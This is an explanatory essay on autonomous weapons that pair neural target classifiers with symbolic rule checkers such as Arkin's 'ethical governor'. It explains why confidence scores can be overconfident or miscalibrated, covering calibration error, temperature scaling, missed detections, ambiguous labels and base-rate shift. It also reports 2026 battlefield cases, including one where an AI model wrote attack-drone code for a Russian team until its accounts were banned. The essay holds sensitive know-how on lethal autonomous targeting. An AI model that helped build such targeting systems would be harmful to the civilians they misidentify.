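# Overconfident neural perception and symbolic rule checkers in lethal weapons

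## A neural classifier, a threshold and a rule checker

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack a target without a further decision by a person. Loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they dive into a target, can work this way. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, binds the people who use such weapons as it binds a soldier with a rifle. They must distinguish combatants from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take precautions before they attack. Since the 2000s, some engineers have tried to program these duties into the weapons.

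Some designs combine a neural network with a rule checker, an approach computer scientists call neuro-symbolic. The neural network, a program that learns from examples, turns camera images into statements such as "this is a tank". The rule checker, a second program, uses those statements to check the proposed attack against explicit logical rules, and vetoes the attack if a rule forbids it. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (Hagos and Rawat, 2024), a survey written at Howard University with US defence funding, explains why this combination is appealing. Neural networks are good at finding patterns in large amounts of data but are hard to interpret, while a person can usually trace how a conclusion follows from written rules.

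The weak point is where the two components meet, because the checker applies its rules to statements that the network supplies. If the network labels a group of mourners as soldiers with a high score, the checker will allow the attack even if its rules contain no errors. This is a missed veto, in which force goes ahead although the rules, given the true facts, forbid it. The opposite error, a needless veto, occurs when the checker stops an attack that the rules, given the true facts, allow.

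### From image to score

The network in these designs is usually a neural classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It receives an image as a grid of numbers. Each of its units, called neurons, multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct label for each example image and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

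The last layer has one neuron per class, and its raw outputs are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little alone. To make the logits comparable, most classifiers pass them through a function called softmax. With K classes and logits $z_1$ to $z_K$, the score for class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Every score then lies between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. For example, if a classifier with the classes "soldiers", "civilians" and "no people" produces the logits 4, 2 and 1 for an image, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. These sum to 64.7, so the scores are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier's answer is "soldiers", and its confidence score, which is the score of the chosen class, is 0.844.

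The formula does not justify reading that number as an 84% chance that soldiers are there. Softmax responds only to the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each of the three leaves the scores unchanged, although every class then has a much weaker signal behind it. Widening the differences raises the top score without changing the answer, so logits of 8, 4 and 2 give "soldiers" 0.980. Because the scores must sum to 1, the classifier divides the full total among the listed classes even when the picture shows something else, such as a herd of cattle. Only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether answers with a score of 0.84 are right 84% of the time, a property called calibration. A classifier is overconfident if its scores are higher than its share of correct answers.

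### From score to symbol

A classic rule checker cannot use the score of 0.844, because its rules are in propositional logic, which joins statements with words such as AND, OR and NOT and treats every statement as either true or false. Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the score produces the symbol "target is soldiers", which the rules can use, but with a threshold of 0.9, the same image produces no such symbol and the attack has no basis.

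A higher threshold leads to fewer missed vetoes but more needless ones. It helps only if the classifier tends to give wrong answers lower scores than right ones. If it gives its mistakes a score of 0.99, a threshold of 0.95 catches none of them. Thresholding also discards information, since scores of 0.81 and 0.999 produce the same symbol when the threshold is 0.8.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan published a complete design for such a rule checker in 2009. They named it the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The US Army Research Office funded the work. The governor sits between the behavioural controller, the part of the robot's software that proposes actions, and the actuators, which carry them out. When the controller proposes lethal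 force, the governor either passes the proposal on or blocks it. If it blocks the proposal, it reports which rule was responsible to the robot's planning software and the human operator.

The design requires only that the perceptual system deliver a pair (p, λ) for every object of interest, where p is a perceptual class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ is a measure of certainty. Mission planners set a threshold τ for each class before the operation starts. A target whose certainty stays below the threshold is not eligible for attack, though the robot could manoeuvre for a better look.

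An evidence generator then produces logical assertions from the perceptual data, the proposed action, mission information such as the boundaries of the area of operations, and outside intelligence. Typical assertions are that perception has properly discriminated the target (the designers use "discriminate" to mean telling a legitimate target from anything else), that the target is inside a permitted kill zone, or that a medical facility is close by. The generator posts them to the evidence blackboard, a shared memory that the rest of the governor reads. It rebuilds the blackboard each time the controller proposes an action.

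The rules, or constraints, are records in two databases. Long-term memory holds those that come from the laws of war, and changing them requires two people's permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Each record states whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation, where it comes from, whether it is active, its meaning in ordinary language, and its logical form. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for example, has the form TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark. When both assertions are on the blackboard, the formula is true and the prohibition applies.

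The check runs only while somebody has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has assumed responsibility. It then goes in a fixed order:

1. The governor tests whether perception has sufficiently discriminated the target. If it has not, there is no attack.
2. It evaluates every active prohibition. All of them must come out false, and a single true one blocks the attack.
3. It evaluates the active obligations. At least one must come out true. If none does, the robot holds its fire even though nothing forbids the attack.
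4. It looks for a proportionate way to carry out the attack, by searching through the available weapons and release positions for the combination that does the least collateral damage while still destroying the target. Where no combination is acceptable, there is no attack.

The order of the steps strongly favors restraint, since an attack must pass every step and the system does not fire if the set of obligations is empty. The fourth step can still permit an attack that kills civilians. In one simulated scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, a full apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor chooses a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. A table in the prototype sets how much collateral damage each level of military necessity permits. The table's values and the weapons' damage radii are hypothetical.

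### The cemetery

In a second scenario, which demonstrates the veto, a simulated drone flies a hunter-killer mission along a fixed path. It may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones, one of which contains a cemetery. There the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral. Its controller proposes lethal force because the designers set it to attack any enemy target that perception has discriminated.

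The blackboard holds four assertions: the target is within the kill zone, it is discriminated, it is near a cultural landmark, and it is a muster (an assembled group of troops). The governor treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition on attacking cultural property evaluates to true. The constraint interpreter, which evaluates the logic, sends a suppression message to the gateway in front of the actuators. The drone resumes its route, and the planning software receives the reason for the suppression.

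A map and a position fix can establish two of the four assertions, that the target is inside a kill zone and that it is close to a cemetery. Only perception can establish that the people below are enemy soldiers. Suppose they are villagers burying a neighbour in a field that no map marks as a cemetery, and a classifier labels them "soldiers" with a score of 0.97. The blackboard now holds three assertions: in the kill zone, discriminated, muster. The prohibition on attacking cultural property evaluates to false because the cemetery assertion, half of its formula, is missing. An obligation to attack enemy musters, like the one the designers wrote for convoys, evaluates to true. The governor permits the attack, with each of its parts working as specified.

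The 2009 simulation could not have exposed this failure, because it began after the drone had correctly and confidently identified the soldiers. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan called it "a major assumption" of their research that a machine can achieve accurate target discrimination, with measures of uncertainty, in the fog of war. They believed this would ultimately prove possible, and they left the methods for weighing evidence about a target to later work. In a later article, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin describes the results as "very preliminary" and lists developing perceptual algorithms that can tell combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" still open.

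The same article gives the best reason to want such a machine, which is that human soldiers do badly by the standard the law sets. Arkin cites a survey by the US Army Surgeon General in which roughly 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting them or by damaging property without need. A robot feels no anger or fear and need not protect itself, so when it is unsure of a target, it can wait where a frightened soldier would shoot first. This argument is sound, but it depends on λ being low when the identification is wrong. If the classifier is overconfident, λ can be high in those cases, and nothing makes the robot wait.

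### When a deep network supplies the certainty

Deep networks, meaning neural networks with many layers, took over image recognition after 2012. The governor's 2009 design requires only that perception produce a class and a certainty. A modern classifier's output fits that format because it consists of a class from a list and a number between 0 and 1. An engineer could quickly connect the classifier to the governor, but no part of the governor would check whether the number is a reliable measure of certainty.

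The substitution changes what λ means. Arkin's group intended λ to grow as evidence accumulates from several sources, which is why the governor can also draw on outside intelligence. A softmax score measures how far one class is ahead of the others on the list for a single input. Standard training also keeps pushing the score of the correct class closer to 1 on the training images.

The fixed list can also keep the governor from responding to surrender or injury. When a target has surrendered or been wounded, the governor's algorithm is meant to reclassify the person as a noncombatant and notify friendly forces to take a prisoner. It can do this only if a symbol for surrender or injury reaches the blackboard. A classifier that learned only "soldier" and "civilian" cannot produce one, so it will label a soldier with raised hands as a soldier, perhaps with a high score.

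A military lawyer can also go through the governor's constraints one record at a time and object to any of them, but nobody can do this with a neural classifier's millions of weights. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) write that the performance of such models can fall steeply outside the conditions of their training data, even when the differences would seem irrelevant to a person, and that these failures are hard to detect. Their example is a weapon that developers train on many kinds of terrain but validate only in temperate Europe, and that then underperforms in the tropics.

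### What is known about weapons in the field

Neural target recognition is now used outside the laboratory. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compiled public information from 2019 to 2024 on 26 military systems with AI or unmanned capabilities and marked 14 of them as deployed, including the Russian Lancet loitering munition, which reportedly has autonomous targeting and has been widely used in Ukraine. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that for most of the war both sides used machine vision at scale only in the last stretch of an attack, to keep a drone locked on to a target that an operator had already chosen.

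Two cases that became public in 2026 go further. In June, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test from about mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, in which ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* includes the description "Everything it sees will be killed." Crews had to send piloted drones afterwards to find out that the AI drones had hit a couple of soldiers and one truck. The claim rests on Kokhanovskyy's word. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and that, officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement.

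The evidence for the other case is firmer. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent it towards the gas station, and it was to choose its own target on the final approach, using a system trained to recognise propane tanks. Investigators who examined wreckage from these attacks found no antennas for a remote operator, a commercial Nvidia minicomputer, and unencrypted code that showed which categories of object the system could recognise and attack. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded beside people before it reached the tanks. On this account, the deaths came from a navigation failure, so the case is not evidence of a classifier confidently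 misreading an image. It does show how much now depends on the classifier's list of target categories. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out that the operators chose a category of target and not a victim.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes attack-drone software that was still in development. A small Russian freelance team used the company's AI model, Claude, to write the code until Anthropic banned its accounts. The team trained a classifier on Ukrainian combat footage and grouped its classes as "enemy" and "friendly", which left no label for civilians. The onboard model could select targets, including a class called "person", and issue the detonation command without a human. The developers also put Russian systems on an allow-list, apparently to spare them. That list is the closest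 thing to a rule checker in any of these cases, and it covers only one side's equipment.

None of these accounts describes a fielded weapon that checks a proposed strike against the laws of war, as the ethical governor would. Small Wars Journal reports that American programmes such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which is developing uncrewed aircraft, aim at "compliance by design", meaning that legal and operational constraints are built into a system from the outset. It does not explain how the software would apply them, and in current American practice a person still makes the final decision to use force. Hagos and Rawat treat military neuro-symbolic systems as a possibility. Armed forces rarely publish their weapon software, so a rule checker could be in service without public knowledge, but in public sources it remains a proposal, while neural perception is already being used to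 kill people.

Anyone adding the missing half has to connect it to a classifier, so the veto will depend on a confidence score. Researchers have spent years on methods to make these scores match how often the classifier is right. Can those methods make a score reliable enough to use in deciding when a weapon must hold its fire?

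## What a confidence score claims and how calibration corrects it

Nobody can check a confidence score of 0.95 on a single image, because the vehicle in the picture either is a tank or is not. Calibration, the match between scores and the share of correct answers, is therefore a property of a collection of images. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the study from which most later work on the subject starts, write this condition as

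$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Here $Y$ is the true label, $\hat{Y}$ is the label the classifier chose and $\hat{P}$ is its confidence score. The probability is taken over all the images, with their true labels, that the classifier might receive in a particular setting. Calling a classifier calibrated therefore means little without naming the setting, such as daylight images from one type of drone.

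The condition covers only the chosen label. A stricter version applies to every class, so that 30% of the images the classifier scores 0.3 for "civilians" really show civilians. Most studies test the weaker version because it is more practical. The difference matters for a weapon. If the classifier scores an image 0.84 for "soldiers" and 0.11 for "civilians", the weaker condition supports the 0.84 but does not ensure that the remaining 0.16 is divided correctly between civilians and an empty field.

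### Measuring the gap

A test set rarely contains many images with exactly the same score, so researchers sort the answers into bins by score, often 15 of equal width. For each bin they compare the average score with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

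$M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in a bin that are correct, and conf is the average score in that bin.

Suppose a vehicle recognition system makes 1,000 detections with scores near 0.95, and 850 of them are correct, a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy. Anyone who trusted the scores would expect about 50 false detections, but there are 150. If the whole test contains 10,000 detections, this bin has a weight of one tenth and adds 0.01 to the ECE. If every other bin were perfectly calibrated, the ECE would be 1%, which looks excellent, even though the faulty bin holds the detections that would pass a weapon's threshold. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.10.

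A reliability diagram plots each bin as a bar, with the score on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's bars reach the diagonal. Bars that stop below it indicate overconfidence, and bars that rise above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, the bar at 0.95 rises only to 0.85, which indicates overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bar represents, so it needs the counts beside it.

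The ECE is an estimate, and it can change a good deal with the number of bins. In a wide bin, overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out, which hides the error. A narrow bin holds few answers, so chance alone produces a gap between confidence and accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared networks of one family and found that whether the more accurate ones looked better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins. Many studies therefore add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the scores and the outcomes, which needs no bins.

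### Why training makes networks overconfident

During training, the usual penalty for an image is the negative logarithm of the score the network gave the correct class. The penalty is 0.105 for a score of 0.9, 0.010 for 0.99, and 0.001 for 0.999. With unlimited data, this penalty would be lowest for a network whose scores match the true probabilities. But a large network can learn to label nearly every image in a finite training set correctly. After that, the main way to lower the penalty is to push the scores closer to 1, which the training algorithm does by widening the differences between the logits. The network then produces equally wide differences on new images, including those it gets wrong.

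Guo and colleagues saw this happen while training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the probabilities got worse and the penalty on the same images began to rise. This network, whose training skipped layers at random, had an ECE of 12.67%. A standard 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for a five-layer network of an older design. ECE also grew when they made networks deeper or wider, and when they weakened weight decay, which keeps the weights small. They did not claim to have proved the cause, but their account became the standard explanation of overconfidence.

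Not all recent neural networks are overconfident. Minderer and colleagues at Google measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that several recent designs were both accurate and well calibrated. Among the best were Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Neither network size nor the amount of earlier training on other images fully explained the differences, so the team suspected that architecture played a role.

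Some later networks are underconfident instead. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested them on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, labelled 86.2% of the images correctly but had an ECE of 0.094, because its scores were too low. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, at 0.038. An underconfident classifier in a weapon would cause more needless vetoes, which is the safer kind of error. But this trade-off between accuracy and calibration disappeared when the team adapted the networks to four sets of medical images, where the convolutional designs were both more accurate and better calibrated. The team attributes the ImageNet result to very large amounts of earlier training on similar pictures. A target recogniser is closer to the medical case, since its developers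 would adapt a general network to a smaller, specialised collection with few classes.

Results from 2026 are mixed too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested simple classifiers built on 16 image networks, using satellite and aerial photographs. On clean images, the average ECE was 0.034 for networks pretrained on such photographs and 0.038 for general ones, but cloud and sensor noise made almost all the networks overconfident. In *MUSE* (2026), a new network for sensing with millimetre-wave radio signals was overconfident on all four test datasets before correction.

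Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, are a separate case because researchers often ask them to state their confidence in words. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) reports that models not specialised in visual reasoning were clearly overconfident, with ECEs above 0.25 in most settings. A stated confidence and a softmax score are different quantities, so good calibration in one does not establish good calibration in the other. A weapon's developer cannot tell from a network's age or fame whether it is overconfident or underconfident, and has to measure this on the finished system.

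### Temperature scaling

The most common correction leaves the network alone and changes only its last step. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

An example classifier produces the logits 4, 1 and 0 for "soldiers", "civilians" and "no people". The table gives its scores at four temperatures.

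| Temperature | "soldiers" | "civilians" | "no people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.736 | 0.164 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.225 |

A temperature above 1 lowers the top score and a temperature below 1 raises it, so the method can correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. At very high temperatures, all three scores approach one third. The label stays the same, because dividing 4, 1 and 0 by the same positive number cannot change which is largest. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't correct wrong labels, and if the people in the picture are civilians, the classifier still labels them "soldiers". With a threshold of 0.8, however, that label passes at a temperature of 1 and fails at a temperature of 2.

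Engineers choose the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest average penalty on labelled images the network did not train on. The search takes a fraction of a second. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% for the standard 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 5.48% to 1.86% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet. More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, which fits a whole table of weights instead of one number, raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.49% because it had about 10,000 parameters to fit on 5,000 images.

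The method also works on newer networks. Hekler and colleagues reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, and *MUSE* reports reductions of 45 to 70%. All of these figures come from test data that resemble the images used to choose the temperature. Guo and colleagues state this resemblance as an assumption, and the correction can fail when conditions change.

Even where the assumption holds, temperature scaling improves a veto less than the drop in ECE suggests. In a two-class classifier, the score depends only on the difference between the two logits, and dividing by $T$ shrinks every difference in the same proportion. An answer that scored 0.99 therefore still ranks above one that scored 0.95, whichever is right, and any threshold on the corrected scores lets through the same answers as some threshold on the raw scores. With three or more classes, the order can shift somewhat. The correction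 helps a mission planner understand what a threshold of 0.95 means in terms of errors, but it barely improves the separation of wrong answers from right ones.

Minderer and colleagues tested whether accuracy or calibration matters more when a system may decline to answer, which for a weapon would mean holding fire. They compared a network whose error rate was 8 percentage points lower with one whose ECE was 0.009 lower, and assigned a fixed penalty to each error and each refusal. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty until the systems refused about 70% of cases. They caution that real penalties are more complicated and could change the result, and the penalty for killing a civilian is especially hard to set. Still, a buyer who could have only one of the two improvements would usually do better with accuracy.

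### Objects that receive no score

The discussion so far assumes an image cropped to a single object that the network has to classify. A drone's camera captures a whole street, so the network is normally an object detector. For each image, a detector returns a list of boxes of any length, each box with a class and a score. A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its box overlaps the true object's box enough. Overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common requirement is at least 0.5.

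*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) explains that researchers compare a classifier's score with its accuracy, but a detector's score with its precision, the share of its detections that are correct. In the earlier example, 850 correct detections out of 1,000 give a precision of 85%. Precision depends on the overlap rule, as *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) makes explicit. A box that overlaps a truck by 0.6 is correct if the rule requires 0.5 and wrong if it requires 0.75, though its score is the same. The same detector can therefore be calibrated under one rule and overconfident under the other. The right rule for a weapon depends on how accurately the munition must hit and what stands next to the truck.

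Precision does not count objects the detector misses. Suppose a square holds ten soldiers and two children, and the detector draws ten boxes marked "soldier", each with a score of 0.9. Nine are correct and the tenth surrounds a post. The scores match the precision exactly, but the detector has missed one soldier and both children. No threshold can catch these errors, because missed objects have no score. Like the unmapped cemetery, the children never reach the ethical governor's blackboard, so they cannot trigger a veto.

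*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors moved from one environment to another, describes a structural limit. Many detectors first propose regions that might contain something and then classify them, so improving the second stage cannot recover an object for which the first proposed no region. The survey therefore lists the share of true objects covered and the calibration of scores as separate requirements.

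Attempts to combine both in one number have had problems. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that detectors produce many detections with scores near zero, which distorts their ECE. The 9,000 other detections in the earlier example could easily have scores near zero and be almost always wrong, as those scores imply. They would then hide a serious fault among the highest scores. *Towards Safe, Real-Time Systems* (2022) describes a different problem with the Brier score for detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. The default calculation gives a better result to a detector that places a very low-scoring box on empty ground than to one that correctly places none. If the calculation covers only the detections made, it ignores missed objects. The study instead computes the score over the true objects, which counts the misses but ignores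 false alarms. A test of a weapon's perception therefore has to report how many people and protected buildings the detector missed, alongside the ECE.

### Calibrated and uninformative

Suppose 70% of the vehicles on a certain road are military. A program that outputs "military, 0.70" for every vehicle, whatever its camera shows, is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But it is useless because it cannot distinguish a tank from an ambulance. It would approve every vehicle as a target at a threshold of 0.6 and none at 0.9.

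Lehmann and colleagues point out that a forecaster which always reports the base rate satisfies the definition of calibration. Their own results come close to illustrating this. A baseline method that learns no image features labelled only 73.9% of the clean images correctly, against about 84% for the pretrained networks, yet its ECE was 0.039, practically the same as theirs. ECE alone would therefore have given no reason to avoid the least accurate system.

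The Brier score does distinguish the two cases. On the road above, the program that always reports 0.70 has a Brier score of 0.21, counting only the score for "military". A calibrated classifier that gives each vehicle either 0.95 or 0.05 has a Brier score of about 0.05. A veto is more useful when scores are near 1 for real targets and near 0 for everything else, which calibration does not guarantee.

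### An average can hide a group

A classifier gives 1,000 answers with a score of 0.90, and 900 are correct, so the bar in the reliability diagram sits on the diagonal. But all 500 answers from midday are correct, and only 400 of the 500 from dusk are. The score is too low at midday and too high at dusk, where the true error rate is 20%, twice the 10% that the score implies. Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because it applies the same temperature to every image and the average score already matches the overall accuracy.

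In a weapon, the groups might be people in the open and people in a village, or men in work clothes and men in uniform. If farmers are the group at 80%, all the errors involve farmers, even though the overall figure looks perfect. Real detectors have such differences. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) found that the reliability of a given score varies with the size of the box around the object, and that this bias makes the detector perform worse. From a drone, box size depends largely on height and distance, so a score of 0.9 could be more or less reliable at 100 metres than at 800.

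Multicalibration, a stricter property, rules this out. It requires the scores to match the share of correct answers within every group on a chosen list. The groups may overlap, so one image can count as "dusk", "village" and "small box" at once. The usual procedure starts with the existing scores, finds a group and a score level where the score and the share of correct answers differ by more than a set tolerance, and shifts the scores there. It repeats this until no such mismatch remains.

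Calibrating scores within each group takes a lot of labelled data. Ten groups and ten score levels make 100 combinations, each of which needs its own labelled examples. With 50 examples in a combination, if the true rate is 90%, the measured rate will often fall between 86% and 94% by chance. The guarantee also covers only groups that somebody thought of and that the system can recognise, so if the list includes time of day and terrain but not funerals, it does not cover mourners as a group.

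### Who decides what counts as correct

Every figure above compares the classifier's answers with labels that people assigned, and disagreements among those people are usually settled by a vote. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how voting affects calibration, using an artificial dataset with three clusters of points. Everyone agrees on the labels of two clusters. In the middle one, 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another, but the vote gives every point the majority's label, so the data don't record the disagreement.

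Temperature scaling on the voted labels chose a temperature of 0.62, which raised the confidence scores. The ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% against the voted labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn in proportion to annotators' actual opinions. The remaining error was concentrated in the disputed cluster, where scaling had made the classifier more confident even though annotators disagreed.

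The effect also appears with photographs. Researchers had collected about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. Calibrating one network to the voted labels gave a best temperature of 2.03 and left an ECE of 4.29% against the full range of human answers. Calibrating it to the full range gave a best temperature of 3.18 and reduced the ECE to 1.51%. Using one randomly chosen annotator's label per picture worked just as well, so the remedy takes little extra effort if an armed force keeps its annotators' individual answers, not just the result of the vote.

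How much this matters depends on the question annotators have to answer. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared Brier scores when the temperature comes from voted labels with scores when it comes from the full range of answers. Voted labels gave a worse score in all nine combinations of network and dataset. The score was worse by an average of only 0.003 for photographs of everyday objects, but by 0.079 for language tasks, in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another.

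Neither study used military images, but "combatant" seems closer to the second kind of question. It is a legal status, and a picture shows only clothes, posture and objects. Combatants are members of an armed force. Civilians lose protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and nobody may attack a soldier who has surrendered. If a man carries a rifle through a village, one annotator may see a fighter and another a shepherd guarding his animals. If seven of ten annotators choose "combatant", a majority vote treats that label as certain, though the evidence doesn't justify certainty. "Tank" is a much safer label, because annotators can settle it by looking.

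Better records of disagreement solve only part of this. A score that matches the annotators perfectly gives the share of them who would choose the label, and they can all be wrong. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis on medical images, finds that label errors harm calibration more than they harm training, and develops a version of temperature scaling that corrects for them. The correction needs an estimate of how often, and in what way, the labels are wrong. For people filmed from the air, getting this estimate means finding out afterwards who they were. If ten analysts all mistake men digging out an irrigation ditch beside a road at night for bomb-layers, the calibration test will count "combatant, 0.95" as correct.

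## Why scores stay high on unfamiliar inputs

A calibration test uses existing labelled images, but a weapon in use processes new images, which may differ in ways that nobody planned for. Computer scientists use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data that developers used to build and tune a system and the data it processes in use. Calibration holds for only one setting, so a shift can make the scores wrong even if the network's weights stay the same.

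A setting combines how common each class is with what the members of each class look like:

$$P(\text{image}, \text{label}) = P(\text{label}) \times P(\text{image} \mid \text{label})$$

If a patrol area holds fewer combatants than the tuning images did, the first factor changes. Fog or a new camera changes the second. Some objects belong to no class on the classifier's list, so the formula has no label for them. An enemy can also arrange the scene in front of the camera, so frequencies from ordinary scenes no longer apply. Each of these makes the scores unreliable in a different way, and correcting for it requires knowing something in advance.

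### Fewer combatants than in the tuning data

Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 95% of the combatants it sees and 2% of the civilians. These rates don't depend on how many combatants are present, but the share of alarms that are correct does. If half of 10,000 people are combatants, the detector raises 4,750 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 98% of its alarms are correct. If only 100 are combatants, it raises 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so 32% are correct.

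Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. With sensitivity $s$, false alarm rate $f$ and proportion of combatants $\pi$,

$$P(\text{combatant} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If a detector classifies 98% of fighters and 98% of civilians correctly, developers who test it on equal numbers of each will correctly report 98% accuracy. But in a village where one adult in a hundred is a fighter, about two out of three of the same detector's alarms will be for civilians.

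Confidence scores inherit the problem, because a calibrated score already contains the proportion of combatants in the tuning data. If each class still looks the same as before, the correction is exact. It works on odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For two classes, a score $p$ that was calibrated at proportion $\pi$ becomes a score $p'$ at the new proportion $\pi'$:

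$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1 that a person is a combatant. If half of the people in the tuning images were combatants but only one in a hundred people in the field is, correcting for the difference divides the odds by 99, giving 0.19 to 1, or a probability of 16%. A mission planner who set the threshold at 0.95 to allow one error in twenty would get more than four errors in every five identifications at that score.

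Temperature scaling cannot make this correction because it rescales the gap between the two logits, whereas a change in class proportions shifts the gap by a fixed amount, here 4.6. The shift leaves the ranking of the images unchanged, so a planner could get the same effect by raising the threshold on the raw score from 0.95 to about 0.9995. Small differences matter at that level, since a raw score of 0.999 corresponds to a probability of 91% in the field and one of 0.9995 to 95%. To confirm that a raw score of 0.9995 is accurate on the tuning data, a tester would have to verify an error rate of one in 2,000.

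The correction also needs the true proportion of combatants, which an armed force rarely knows. Suppose planners assume that one person in ten is a combatant when the truth is one in a hundred. If they set the threshold at the score where they expect to be right 95% of the time, they will be right 63% of the time at that score.

Planners could try to estimate the proportion of combatants from the alarms. If the detector raises an alarm for a share $a$ of the people it sees, the formula above gives $\pi = (a - f)/(s - f)$. With alarms for 2.93% of people, the estimate is 1%, which is correct. But this works only if the false alarm rate is still 2%. If dust or a new camera angle raises it to 3% in a place with no combatants, the estimate is 1.1%, and the planners will conclude that about one person in a hundred is a combatant.

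It is also unclear which proportion of combatants to use, because it differs between a trench line and the road behind it, and between noon and midnight. The ethical governor can draw on outside intelligence, which might supply a figure for a kill zone, but that figure would be a judgement rather than a count.

A second look can help even without that figure. Each alarm multiplies the odds that a person is a combatant by $0.95/0.02$, or 47.5. If one person in a hundred is a combatant, a second independent alarm would raise the probability from 32% to 96%. But two frames of the same man carrying the same shovel are not independent, because whatever misled the network in one frame will probably mislead it in the next. The real gain is therefore smaller, and calculating it requires studying repeated errors.

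### Fog, night and new sensors

Fog, a steeper camera angle or a different sensor changes the network's input. Training adjusted the weights to produce wide gaps between logits, and so high scores, on the training images. It did not require narrower gaps on unfamiliar images, so accuracy can fall while the scores stay high. The US Air Force ran into this problem when a target recogniser had to work from a new viewing angle.

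*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. Networks often rely on fine texture because it predicts the label well in the training images. A change of conditions disturbs texture more than shape, so the network can match a pattern of noise to a class and give that class a high score.

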